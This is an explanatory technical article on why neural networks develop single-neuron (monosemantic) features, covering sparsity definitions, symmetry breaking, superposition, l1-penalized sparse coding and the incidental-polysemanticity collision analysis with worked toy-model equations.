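# Why neural networks develop sparse features carried by single neurons

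## Neurons, features and the different meanings of "sparse"

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A typical hidden layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, then applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation for the given input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones.

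Some neurons learn to respond to only one feature that a person can name, though nobody assigns it to them. These neurons are called monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) reports a neuron in a language model for Python code that is active on an opening quotation mark, single or double. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

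Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, point out that if all neurons were monosemantic, this would be no harder than describing each neuron and its connections, but that a polysemantic neuron's activation doesn't show which of its meanings applies.

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is inside quotation marks" (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Elhage and colleagues consider three ways to make this definition more precise. The first counts any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of features. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which leaves out any that people don't understand yet. They lean towards the third, which counts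 properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

Most of the work on this subject assumes that a network with n features and m hidden neurons has hidden activations x₁W₁ + … + xₙWₙ, where x_i is the strength of feature i on the current input and W_i is the feature's encoding, a vector of m weights, one per neuron. The encodings form a table W with one row per feature and one column per neuron. A feature is a single-neuron feature if its row has one large entry and the rest are near zero, and a neuron is monosemantic if the same is true of its column. These properties often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If two features have encodings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both are single-neuron features, but the neuron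 they share is polysemantic. If there is only one feature and its encoding is (0.7, 0.7), both neurons are monosemantic, but the feature is spread over two of them.

### Four things called sparse

Researchers use "sparse" for at least four properties of a network:

1. Few neurons are active on any given input. This is activation sparsity, or population sparseness in neuroscience.
2. A given neuron is active on few inputs. Neuroscientists call this lifetime sparseness.
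3. A feature's encoding has few large entries, in the extreme case one.
4. Most connection weights are exactly zero, which is weight sparsity.

*A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* defines both neuroscience terms, which describe the same table of responses, with one row per neuron and one column per input. Population sparseness describes the responses of all neurons to one input, and lifetime sparseness describes the responses of one neuron to all inputs. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* applies one formula to both, 1 − E[r]²/E[r²], where r is the response and E is the average. The result is 0 when all responses are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate. If 5% of neurons are active on the average input, then the average neuron is active on 5% of inputs, because both figures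 equal the fraction of active entries in the table. But one neuron may be active on every input while its neighbours are nearly silent, and the same study notes that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes.

Weight sparsity is further removed from sparse features. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, compared with 1 in 4 activations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some blocks of weights for each input, but Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because almost all the weights in those blocks are nonzero.

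Neither activation sparsity nor lifetime sparseness ensures that a neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose each input contains exactly one of 200 equally common features, and a layer has 100 neurons. Neuron 1 fires on features 1 and 2, neuron 2 on features 3 and 4, and so on. Each input then activates one neuron in a hundred, and each neuron is active on one input in a hundred, but each neuron responds to two unrelated features.

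Training often will not avoid this by giving each neuron one feature and ignoring the other hundred. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a smaller case. Take one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model can predict the token with certainty in a quarter of cases and must split its probability among three tokens in the rest, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this effect in practice when they trained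 models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and still found polysemantic neurons.

### A toy autoencoder

Much of the theory uses a network small enough to analyse by hand. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues studied one whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research note that grew into *What Causes Polysemanticity?* by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), simplified it by dropping the bias terms, the constants that a layer usually adds to its outputs:

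output = ReLU(W Wᵀ x)

Here x lists the strengths of the n features. The product Wᵀx gives the activations of the m hidden neurons, which are linear because they have no activation function. The ReLU applies only after W maps these activations back to n numbers.

The training data could hardly be simpler. Each input has one feature at strength 1 and all others at 0, so there are n inputs in total. When feature i is present, output number j equals ReLU(W_i · W_j), where the dot stands for the inner product: positive when two vectors meet at less than 90 degrees, zero at a right angle, negative beyond it. The total squared error is then

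L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² ]

where |W_i| is the length of the encoding. The first term, the feature benefit, falls to zero when each encoding has length 1. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces in the output for feature j. The version in *Toy Models of Superposition* differs in its data as well as its biases: there each feature is absent with a set probability and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1, so several can occur at once, and some features count for more in the loss than others.

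Zero loss requires encodings of length 1, with no acute angle between any two. With two features and two neurons, the encodings (1, 0) and (0, 1) achieve this. So do (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because the ReLU on the output sets the negative signal to zero. The second solution works only if the features never occur together. If both were present, their contributions to the neuron would cancel and both outputs would be zero.

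### Rotating the hidden layer

With the encodings (1, 0) and (0, 1), neuron 1 holds x₁ and neuron 2 holds x₂. Rotating both encodings by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so neuron 1 now holds 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and neuron 2 holds 0.71(x₁ + x₂). Both neurons have become polysemantic, but the loss is unchanged because the output depends only on the encodings' lengths and the angle between them, which rotation preserves. In matrix terms, a rotation Q replaces W by WQ, and WQ(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

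Rotating a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the loss unchanged, a property called rotational symmetry. Only rotating the pair of features by a multiple of 90 degrees puts each feature on a single neuron, so a low loss gives no reason to expect readable neurons here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue that polysemantic responses can be a property of the coordinate system, since rotating back recovers everything.

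Individual neurons can matter only if something breaks the rotational symmetry. An ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the activations to the loss, breaks it because the penalty is 1 for the encoding (1, 0) but 1.41 for the same encoding rotated by 45 degrees. An activation function such as ReLU on the hidden neurons also breaks it, because it acts on each coordinate separately. The training algorithm can break it too. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the update of each weight individually, on a small matrix-fitting task. Rotating the starting weights changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, while the matrix that gradient descent found stayed the same up to rounding error.

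Each neuron in a hidden layer corresponds to one coordinate axis, and together these axes form the layer's neuron basis. The basis is privileged when something in training makes these axes special. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking about single neurons, but it does not guarantee that features line up with individual neurons.

Large models can also have this symmetry. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested a 200-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They changed one normalisation step so that rotation would not affect it, then rotated the whole stream at random and adjusted the surrounding weights to match. The loss, about 3.02, barely changed. Yet the activations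 of their trained models still tended to align with the axes. They measured this using excess kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian (a bell curve). Features that lie in random directions should give roughly Gaussian coordinates. The measured tails were far heavier, and a random rotation reduced the excess kurtosis almost exactly to zero.

### Swapping neurons, and the loss landscape

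Neural networks also have permutation symmetry, meaning that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a linear hidden layer can undergo any invertible transformation without changing the network's function, provided that the next layer can undo it. An activation function that only rescales the whole vector according to its length allows rotations. One that applies the same function to each neuron separately, as ReLU does, still allows permutations.

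Swapping two neurons exchanges two columns of the table W, so a row with one large entry still has one large entry, though it may be in a different column. Permutation symmetry therefore leaves open which neuron will carry a feature. Under rotational symmetry, the feature may not be carried by a single neuron at all.

The consequences for training are easiest to picture as terrain, where each weight has its own horizontal direction and the height is the loss. This surface is called the loss landscape, and gradient descent moves downhill on it. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. A saddle is a point where the ground is level but falls in some directions and rises in others, like a mountain pass.

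*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) offers an example with two interchangeable weights:

L(w₁, w₂) = log( ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²] + 1 )

The loss is zero when the weights sum to 3 and multiply to 2, which happens at (1, 2) and at (2, 1). The line w₁ = w₂ runs between these minima. Its lowest point is near w₁ = w₂ = 1.44, where the loss is about 0.01. This point is a saddle, because moving along the line raises the loss while pulling the weights apart lowers it. Everywhere on the line, the slope points along the line, so weights that start exactly equal stay equal.

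Real layers have many more such copies. Ten neurons with distinct weights can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent ways. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) built paths between these arrangements by bringing the incoming weights of two neurons together, equalising their outgoing weights, and retracing the route with the neurons exchanged. Such a path between two minima must cross a saddle. Rotations differ because one can turn the layer gradually without changing the loss, so the equally good solutions form a continuous set with equal loss.

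### Superposition

The examples so far had enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which corresponds to the toy autoencoder with one neuron and encodings 1 and −1. Each of two features is present, at strength 1, with probability p, independently of the other. A network that keeps one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of p. A network that stores both fails only when both are present, so its expected error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 it cuts the error to a tenth. Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the two most important got a dimension each and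 the network dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Papers on superposition also call such rarely present features "sparse". This fifth use of the word describes the data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of these networks, which are tight when features are very rare.

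Under superposition, some neurons must be polysemantic, because n features cannot each have their own neuron when n exceeds the number of neurons, m. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. In the pair rotated by 45 degrees, two features lie at right angles in the space of two neurons, and both neurons are polysemantic. With the encodings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both features use the first neuron and neither uses the second.

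## An ℓ1 penalty on activations: how one neuron wins each feature

The practice of penalizing a network's activity comes from research on vision. Simple cells, which are neurons in the mammalian primary visual cortex, each respond to edges and bars at a particular position, orientation and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that this tuning reflects the sparse structure of natural images, each of which can be described with only a few elements from a large set. They wrote an algorithm that searches for such descriptions and compared the elements it learned with simple cells.

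### Sparse coding

The algorithm describes an image patch I as a weighted sum of small template images, the basis functions:

I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The coefficient a_i plays the role of a neuron's activation, and the basis function φ_i is the pattern that this neuron adds to the reconstruction. Learning lowers the cost

E = |I − Σ a_iφ_i|² + λ Σ S(a_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets how strongly. With S(a) = |a|, this is an ℓ1 penalty. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) and got similar results from all three. They used the logarithm in their main experiment, but ℓ1 has since become the usual choice.

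Among activity patterns of equal length, all three penalties are lowest for those on an axis, where only one coefficient is nonzero. The logarithmic penalty, for example, is 0.69 at (1, 0) and 0.81 at (0.71, 0.71), so it breaks rotational symmetry just as the ℓ1 penalty does.

For each patch, the algorithm first finds the coefficients that minimise E while holding the basis functions fixed. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the average error over many patches. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) describes the first phase as weeding out units with low activity, after which the basis functions learn from the resulting error. Over many rounds, this favours basis functions that still reconstruct images well when most coefficients are near zero.

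Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from components they had chosen: single pixels, striped gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions (small striped patches that fade out at the edges). From random starting points, the learned basis functions recovered all three sets of components. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the basis functions were localised, oriented and selective for scale. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, instead gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. The learned functions' coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for random basis functions under the same penalty, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

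The artificial images give better evidence about single-neuron features than photographs do, because the experimenters knew what features they had put in. Nobody knows the true features of photographs, and the features learned from them only partly match those of real cells. Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023), in *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, point out that classical sparse coding produces too many sharply tuned units with several elongated stripes, and too few of the blob-like units that researchers also find in macaques. They credit an earlier model, which limited the number of active neurons instead of their average activity, with a more realistic variety of shapes.

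Olshausen also showed that the activity penalty is equivalent to an assumption about the data. Minimising E approximates a search for the basis functions that make the images most probable, if the coefficients are independent and each follows a distribution proportional to exp(−βS(a)), where β is a constant. For the ℓ1 penalty, this distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. For a squared penalty, it is a Gaussian. The joint distribution of independent Gaussian coefficients with equal variance is unchanged by rotation, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. The assumption can also be wrong for the data. If two features usually occur together, an encoding that mixes them can have a smaller ℓ1 penalty than one that gives each feature its own neuron.

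In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field used more basis functions than the images have effective dimensions. Many basis functions then overlap, and several combinations could reconstruct the same patch. The penalty keeps only the functions needed to reconstruct the patch active, so a unit's response depends on which other units are available and is no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels.

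The algorithm can lower the ℓ1 penalty without making the code sparser. If it halves every coefficient and doubles every basis function, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty halves. Repeating this step drives the penalty towards zero. Olshausen notes that the basis functions will grow without bound unless they are normalised, a remedy he admits is "rather ad hoc". In the 1996 experiments, the algorithm adapted the length of each basis function to keep the variance of all coefficients equal. Other versions fix the length of every basis function at 1.

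The toy autoencoder avoids the loophole because it uses the same weights to encode and decode. Halving W halves the hidden activations, but it also cuts the signal reaching the output ReLU to a quarter, and there is no separate decoder to scale it back up.

### Three forces on an encoding

In sparse coding, units compete to represent each new image. The toy autoencoder computes its hidden activations with a single multiplication, Wᵀx, so the competition has to happen in the weights during training. *Incidental polysemanticity* traces it step by step.

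Each input contains one feature at strength 1, so when feature i is present, the hidden activations are simply the entries of W_i. An ℓ1 penalty on the activations therefore adds a multiple of ‖W_i‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of those entries, to the loss for each feature. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the encoding at the rate

dW_i/dt = (1 − |W_i|²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i)

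where t is training time. Differentiating the loss puts a factor of 4 in front of the first two terms. The equation divides it out, so λ here is a quarter of the coefficient in the loss.

The first term is the feature benefit. It multiplies every entry by the same factor, which lengthens a short encoding without changing its direction. The second is interference, which pushes W_i away from any encoding at an acute angle to it. The third comes from the penalty and pulls every nonzero entry towards zero with the same strength, regardless of the entry's size. A penalty on squared activations would instead pull each entry in proportion to its size, so the encoding would shrink but keep its direction.

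Leave interference aside for a moment and consider one entry with absolute value w. It changes at the rate

(1 − |W_i|²) w − λ

which is positive if w is above the threshold

θ = λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

and negative if w is below it. Entries above the threshold grow and entries below it shrink, until they reach zero. An entry at zero stays there, because the feature benefit is proportional to the entry and so has nothing to amplify, while the penalty opposes any small departure.

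The threshold rises as the encoding approaches length 1, because the reconstruction error that drives growth shrinks while the pull of the penalty stays constant. Early in training, the encoding may still be short, and at |W_i|² = 0.5 the threshold is only 2λ. By |W_i|² = 0.95 it has reached 20λ.

After that the length changes slowly, because the feature benefit and the penalty nearly balance. Setting the rate of change of |W_i|² to zero gives 1 − |W_i|² ≈ λ‖W_i‖₁/|W_i|², and substituting this into the formula for the threshold cancels λ:

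θ ≈ |W_i|² / ‖W_i‖₁

The threshold on the right-hand side is a weighted average of the absolute entries, with more weight on larger ones. It can't be lower than their ordinary average, so any surviving entry below that average must be shrinking. When the small entries reach zero, they drop out, which raises the average of the remaining ones and the threshold with it. Eventually only one entry is left, and it neither grows nor shrinks because the threshold equals its absolute value.

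Which entry survives depends on the random starting weights. Under the equation for w, the gap between any two nonzero entries grows at rate 1 − |W_i|², which is the same for every pair, so no entry can overtake another. Without interference, the neuron whose starting weight for a feature is largest in absolute value always ends up carrying it, even though it is no better suited to the feature than its neighbours.

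### The landscape for two neurons

With two neurons and no penalty, every encoding of length 1 has zero loss, so the solutions form a circle around the origin. With the ℓ1 penalty, the loss on this circle is lowest where the circle crosses an axis and highest midway between the axes.

When λ = 0.05 and both neurons carry the feature equally, with entries w, the forces balance at (1 − 2w²)w = 0.05, which gives w ≈ 0.68. This even split is a saddle point. Moving both entries up or down together raises the loss, and training brings them back. But if one becomes slightly larger than the other, the difference grows at the rate 1 − |W_i|², here about 0.073, and so doubles about every 9.5 units of time.

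If one neuron carries the feature alone, the balance condition is (1 − w²)w = 0.05, which gives w ≈ 0.97. The loss for the feature is about 0.20, compared with 0.28 at the even split. The second neuron's entry would grow only if it were already above 0.97, so a small disturbance dies away and the point is a minimum. There are four such minima, at about ±0.97 on each axis.

An encoding that starts at (0.5, 0.4) shows both phases. The threshold is initially 0.085, below both entries, so both grow. Within 3 units of time they reach roughly (0.76, 0.58), and the threshold has risen to the level of the second entry. The first entry then keeps growing, while the second shrinks and reaches zero at a time of about 27. For most of that time, the encoding moves slowly along the valley floor and the reconstruction hardly changes.

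Larger layers have more saddles of the same kind. If a feature's encoding has length about 1 and is spread evenly over k neurons, each entry is about 1/√k, so the ℓ1 penalty is roughly proportional to √k. For any k above 1, a small inequality between the entries will grow.

The origin is also a minimum, and there the network doesn't represent the feature. When the encoding is very short, the threshold is close to λ, so with λ = 0.05 an encoding that starts at (0.04, 0.04) shrinks to zero. This limits how strong the penalty can be. For k equal entries w, the push (1 − kw²)w is at most about 0.385/√k, so an even split over k neurons can't persist if λ exceeds this. A random start over m neurons resembles an even split, with entries of about 1/√m, so *Incidental polysemanticity* assumes that λ is small enough not to wipe out all the weights at once.

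### How long it takes

In a wide layer, the sum ‖W_i‖₁ gives a rough count of the neurons that still carry a feature. If m′ entries of similar size remain and the encoding has length about 1, the sum is about √m′. *Incidental polysemanticity* proves that, without interference and under mild assumptions about the random start, the sum goes through three stages, up to constant factors:

- It stays near √m until t is about 1/(λ√m).
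- It then falls in proportion to 1/(λt).
- It levels off at a constant when t reaches about 1/λ.

The number of neurons that carry the feature is roughly the square of this sum, so it falls as 1/(λt)². The process slows down because gaps between entries grow at a rate of about λ‖W_i‖₁, which itself decreases as entries disappear. If the sum falls at the rate λ‖W_i‖₁², the solution is

‖W_i‖₁ = 1 / (1/√m + λt)

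For 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, this formula gives the following course:

| Training time t | Predicted ‖W_i‖₁ | Predicted number of nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 316 | 158 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

Three quarters of the entries disappear in the first 0.3% of the time, but going from the last hundred or so to one takes about 90% of it. The total time depends almost entirely on the penalty λ. Doubling λ halves the time, while doubling the number of neurons hardly changes it.

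vlecomte, in *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding affected by feature benefit*, published the code that compares these curves with the actual dynamics. (The account belongs to Victor Lecomte, who led the theoretical work.) The simulation follows a single encoding with the same m and λ as in the table. It draws starting entries from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.9/√m, takes their absolute values, applies the feature benefit and the penalty in steps of 0.5, and deletes each entry that falls to zero, until one remains. It then plots the measured sum and count against the predictions.

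The predicted curves set all the unknown constants to 1, which makes the decline slightly too fast. For entries drawn from a bell curve, the equations give an initial rate of decline of about 0.57 λ‖W_i‖₁² and two or three times as many survivors midway through as the table shows. The two-neuron example took 27 units of time, while 1/λ is 20. The proof covers the order of magnitude and the shape of the curve, which is probably sufficient for a researcher to tell whether a training run is long enough for single-neuron features to form.

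### Adding interference back

The proof does not cover all three forces together. At a random start, the strength of interference along W_i is proportional to n/m, the number of features per neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* argues that the feature benefit dominates whenever there are at least as many neurons as features. This is doubtful when n = m. With the starting weights from the simulation, interference is about 0.33 n/m and the feature benefit is about 0.15, so interference is initially stronger. With sixteen neurons per feature, interference is only about 0.02.

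Interference between features fades quickly. When two encodings form an acute angle, interference pushes them apart, and their inner product decays exponentially, at a rate of about 2 once both have length near 1. Sparsification takes about 1/λ, which is much longer when λ is small. Interference matters again only late in training, if two features have settled on the same neuron. This is how a neuron can end up with two features even when other neurons are free.

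The results of training the complete model matched the simplified theory's prediction. With 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, every weight ended at zero or close to 1 or −1, so the encodings aligned fully with the neuron basis.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a very simple network. Only one feature is present at a time, the hidden neurons are linear, and the encoder and decoder share weights. *Incidental polysemanticity* also acknowledges that ℓ1 penalties on activations are uncommon in practice and are not the main reason modern networks have a privileged basis. Shi and colleagues similarly regard the later paper's mechanism, in which a penalty or noise preserves an assignment that began by chance, as established in stylised settings and observed in trained models.

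### What the penalty costs

The ℓ1 penalty that removes small activations also shrinks the remaining ones. In the two-neuron example, the remaining entry settled at 0.97 instead of 1. The output is the square of that entry, so the network reconstructs a feature of strength 1 as 0.95.

Suppose a neuron should represent a feature of strength a, and training sets its activation z to minimise (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Every surviving activation shrinks by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this shrinkage to the statistician Robert Tibshirani, who described it in 1996 as a property of ℓ1 penalties.

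The measurements come mainly from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a language model's activations using a larger set of rarely active units. In *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) compared the lengths of the reconstructed and original vectors in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original length. Length is an indirect measure, because an autoencoder that misses a feature can also return a vector that is too short.

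*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) separates errors in choosing units from errors in setting their activation strengths. The study held fixed the decoder and the set of units that an ℓ1 autoencoder had activated for each input, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. So the autoencoder had mostly picked usable units but set their activations too low. In an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no ℓ1 penalty, the same procedure improved the reconstruction somewhat but left the average strength unchanged, as one would expect if the penalty caused the low activations.

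Shrinkage is hard to avoid by adjusting λ, because a weaker penalty shrinks activations less but also removes fewer of them. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace this difficulty to the encoder having to both detect which features are present and estimate how strong they are. The penalty helps detection by keeping the number of active units down, but it only biases estimation. Their design uses separate parts of the encoder for the two jobs and applies the penalty, as far as possible, to detection alone.

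The other drawback is dead neurons, which are inactive on every input. In the toy autoencoder, a neuron is dead once its weights for all features have reached zero, and the penalty then keeps them at zero. Spare neurons in a wide layer can die without harm. But if there are as many neurons as features, and each feature settles on the neuron with its largest starting weight, about 37% of the neurons will receive no feature, before any correction from interference.

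A hidden neuron with a ReLU can also die because its gradient vanishes. The penalty lowers the neuron's activation whenever it is active, and if this pushes the input to the ReLU below zero for every training example, both the neuron's output and the slope of the ReLU are zero on all of them. Neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty then changes the neuron's incoming weights, so the neuron can't recover even if the network is failing to represent a feature it could carry. People who train sparse autoencoders have to revive such neurons, for example by giving them new weights partway through training or by adding another term to the loss. Both remedies add complexity and can substantially increase the compute needed for training.

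## When two features end up on one neuron

The ℓ1 penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, but it acts on each feature's encoding separately, so two features that share a neuron have the same total penalty as two features on separate neurons. Some neurons therefore end up carrying two features by chance, because of the random initialization. *Incidental polysemanticity* is named after this effect.

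### Counting collisions

Without interference, a feature ends up on the neuron where its starting weight is largest in absolute value. Every neuron is equally likely to hold that weight, so two given features start out most aligned with the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of features, and the expected number of collisions is therefore

n(n−1) / (2m)

where three features on one neuron count as three collisions. The arithmetic is that of the birthday problem. Twenty-three people have a better than even chance of including a shared birthday, although at least 342 days of the year remain free, because they form 253 pairs. Likewise, spare neurons don't prevent collisions until m is roughly as large as n².

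Two features that collide on a neuron don't always both keep it. Suppose the encodings of features i and j both have a large entry on neuron k and share no other neuron. Their inner product is then W_ik W_jk. If the entries have opposite signs, this product is negative and the features don't interfere, as with the encodings (1, 0) and (−1, 0). *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision. Both features keep the neuron, which is positive for one and negative for the other.

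If the signs are equal, the collision is malign, and interference shrinks both entries:

dW_ik/dt = −W_ik W_jk²  and  dW_jk/dt = −W_jk W_ik²

Each entry shrinks at a relative rate equal to the square of the other, so the smaller one shrinks faster. With entries of 0.8 and 0.5, the larger shrinks at a relative rate of 0.25 and the smaller at 0.64. Once the smaller entry reaches zero, the pressure on the larger one ends. The feature whose entry fell to zero now has a shorter encoding, so its remaining entries, if it has any, can grow and another neuron can carry the feature instead.

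Half of all collisions should have opposite signs, which predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. In the training runs with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons did fall in proportion to 1/m, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. At the two ends of that range, the formulas give:

| | m = 256 | m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions | 127.5 | 8.0 |
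| Expected polysemantic neurons | 64 | 4 |
| Share of all neurons | 25% | 0.1% |

Even with sixteen neurons per feature, about four neurons carry two features. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

The derivation is too rough to justify such a close fit at m = 256. With so few neurons, three or more features often start on the same one, and the features that lose malign collisions have to move to other neurons. But a different count leads to the same formula. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive entry and one for a negative entry, and each place can hold one feature. If 256 features land at random in 512 places, half the places are full, and about a quarter of the neurons have both places full, which again gives 64. For other sizes the count is m(n/2m)², which equals n²/(4m). There is still no proof of how often the largest starting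 entry stays the largest once there is interference.

### Features that occur together

All of this assumes training data in which two features never appear at once. A reader commenting on *Incidental polysemanticity* guessed that the result was very sensitive to this assumption. Two features that share a neuron cancel each other when both are present, and the reader predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero, if each feature appeared independently with a high enough probability and training lasted long enough.

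The reply conceded the dependence but defended the assumption as fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. On that view, the race between neurons should usually decide the outcome, though neither side had run the experiment.

The equations suggest that timing matters as well as frequency. If two features have already settled on one neuron with opposite signs, giving one of them a small entry ε on an unused neuron reduces the error on inputs that contain both, but only in proportion to ε², while the ℓ1 penalty rises in proportion to ε. When ε is small enough, the added penalty exceeds the reduction in error. Longer training would therefore not undo a finished collision in this model, even if the features sometimes occur together. Co-occurrence would have to separate them earlier, while both still have nonzero entries on other neurons.

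Frequent co-occurrence can also cause polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this for sparse autoencoders. In its analysis, the effect depends on how often two features are present together, not on whether they are correlated, so it also applies to two common but independent features. More co-occurrence would thus discourage storing features with opposite signs on one neuron, but could encourage units that respond to a combination.

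Sharing by sign also requires hidden neurons that can go negative, which rules out neurons with a ReLU. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features could still share a ReLU neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the rest of the network can use the context to tell them apart. Lecomte and co-authors later obtained the same kind of collision with noise in the hidden layer, so the ℓ1 penalty is not the only possible cause.

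### When neurons are scarce

The more familiar explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a layer has fewer neurons than there are useful features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide its neurons in that case. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum includes i itself. Capacity is 1 for an encoding at right angles to all the others and falls towards 0 as overlap increases. The capacities in a layer add up to at most m, so C_i works as the fraction of a dimension that belongs to feature i. The encodings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a capacity of 1 each, while (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have ½ each.

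If extra capacity never raises the loss, the best allocation gives each feature capacity until a little more would lower the loss by no more than a threshold common to all features. For some features, more capacity would still lower the loss by more than the threshold even when they have a full dimension, so they don't share that dimension. For others, even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less than the threshold, so they get none. Only the features in between share dimensions.

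Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that must compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, by squaring m weighted sums of the features, adding up the squares and adding a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

where k is the average of x_i⁴. It is 3 for a Gaussian, so k − 3 is the excess kurtosis. The left-hand sum measures how far the network is from giving each feature its correct weight, and the right-hand sum measures interference. Rarely present features have a large k, which makes interference relatively cheap. When k is 3 or less, sharing never pays: the m most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest. Above 3, features of middling importance share.

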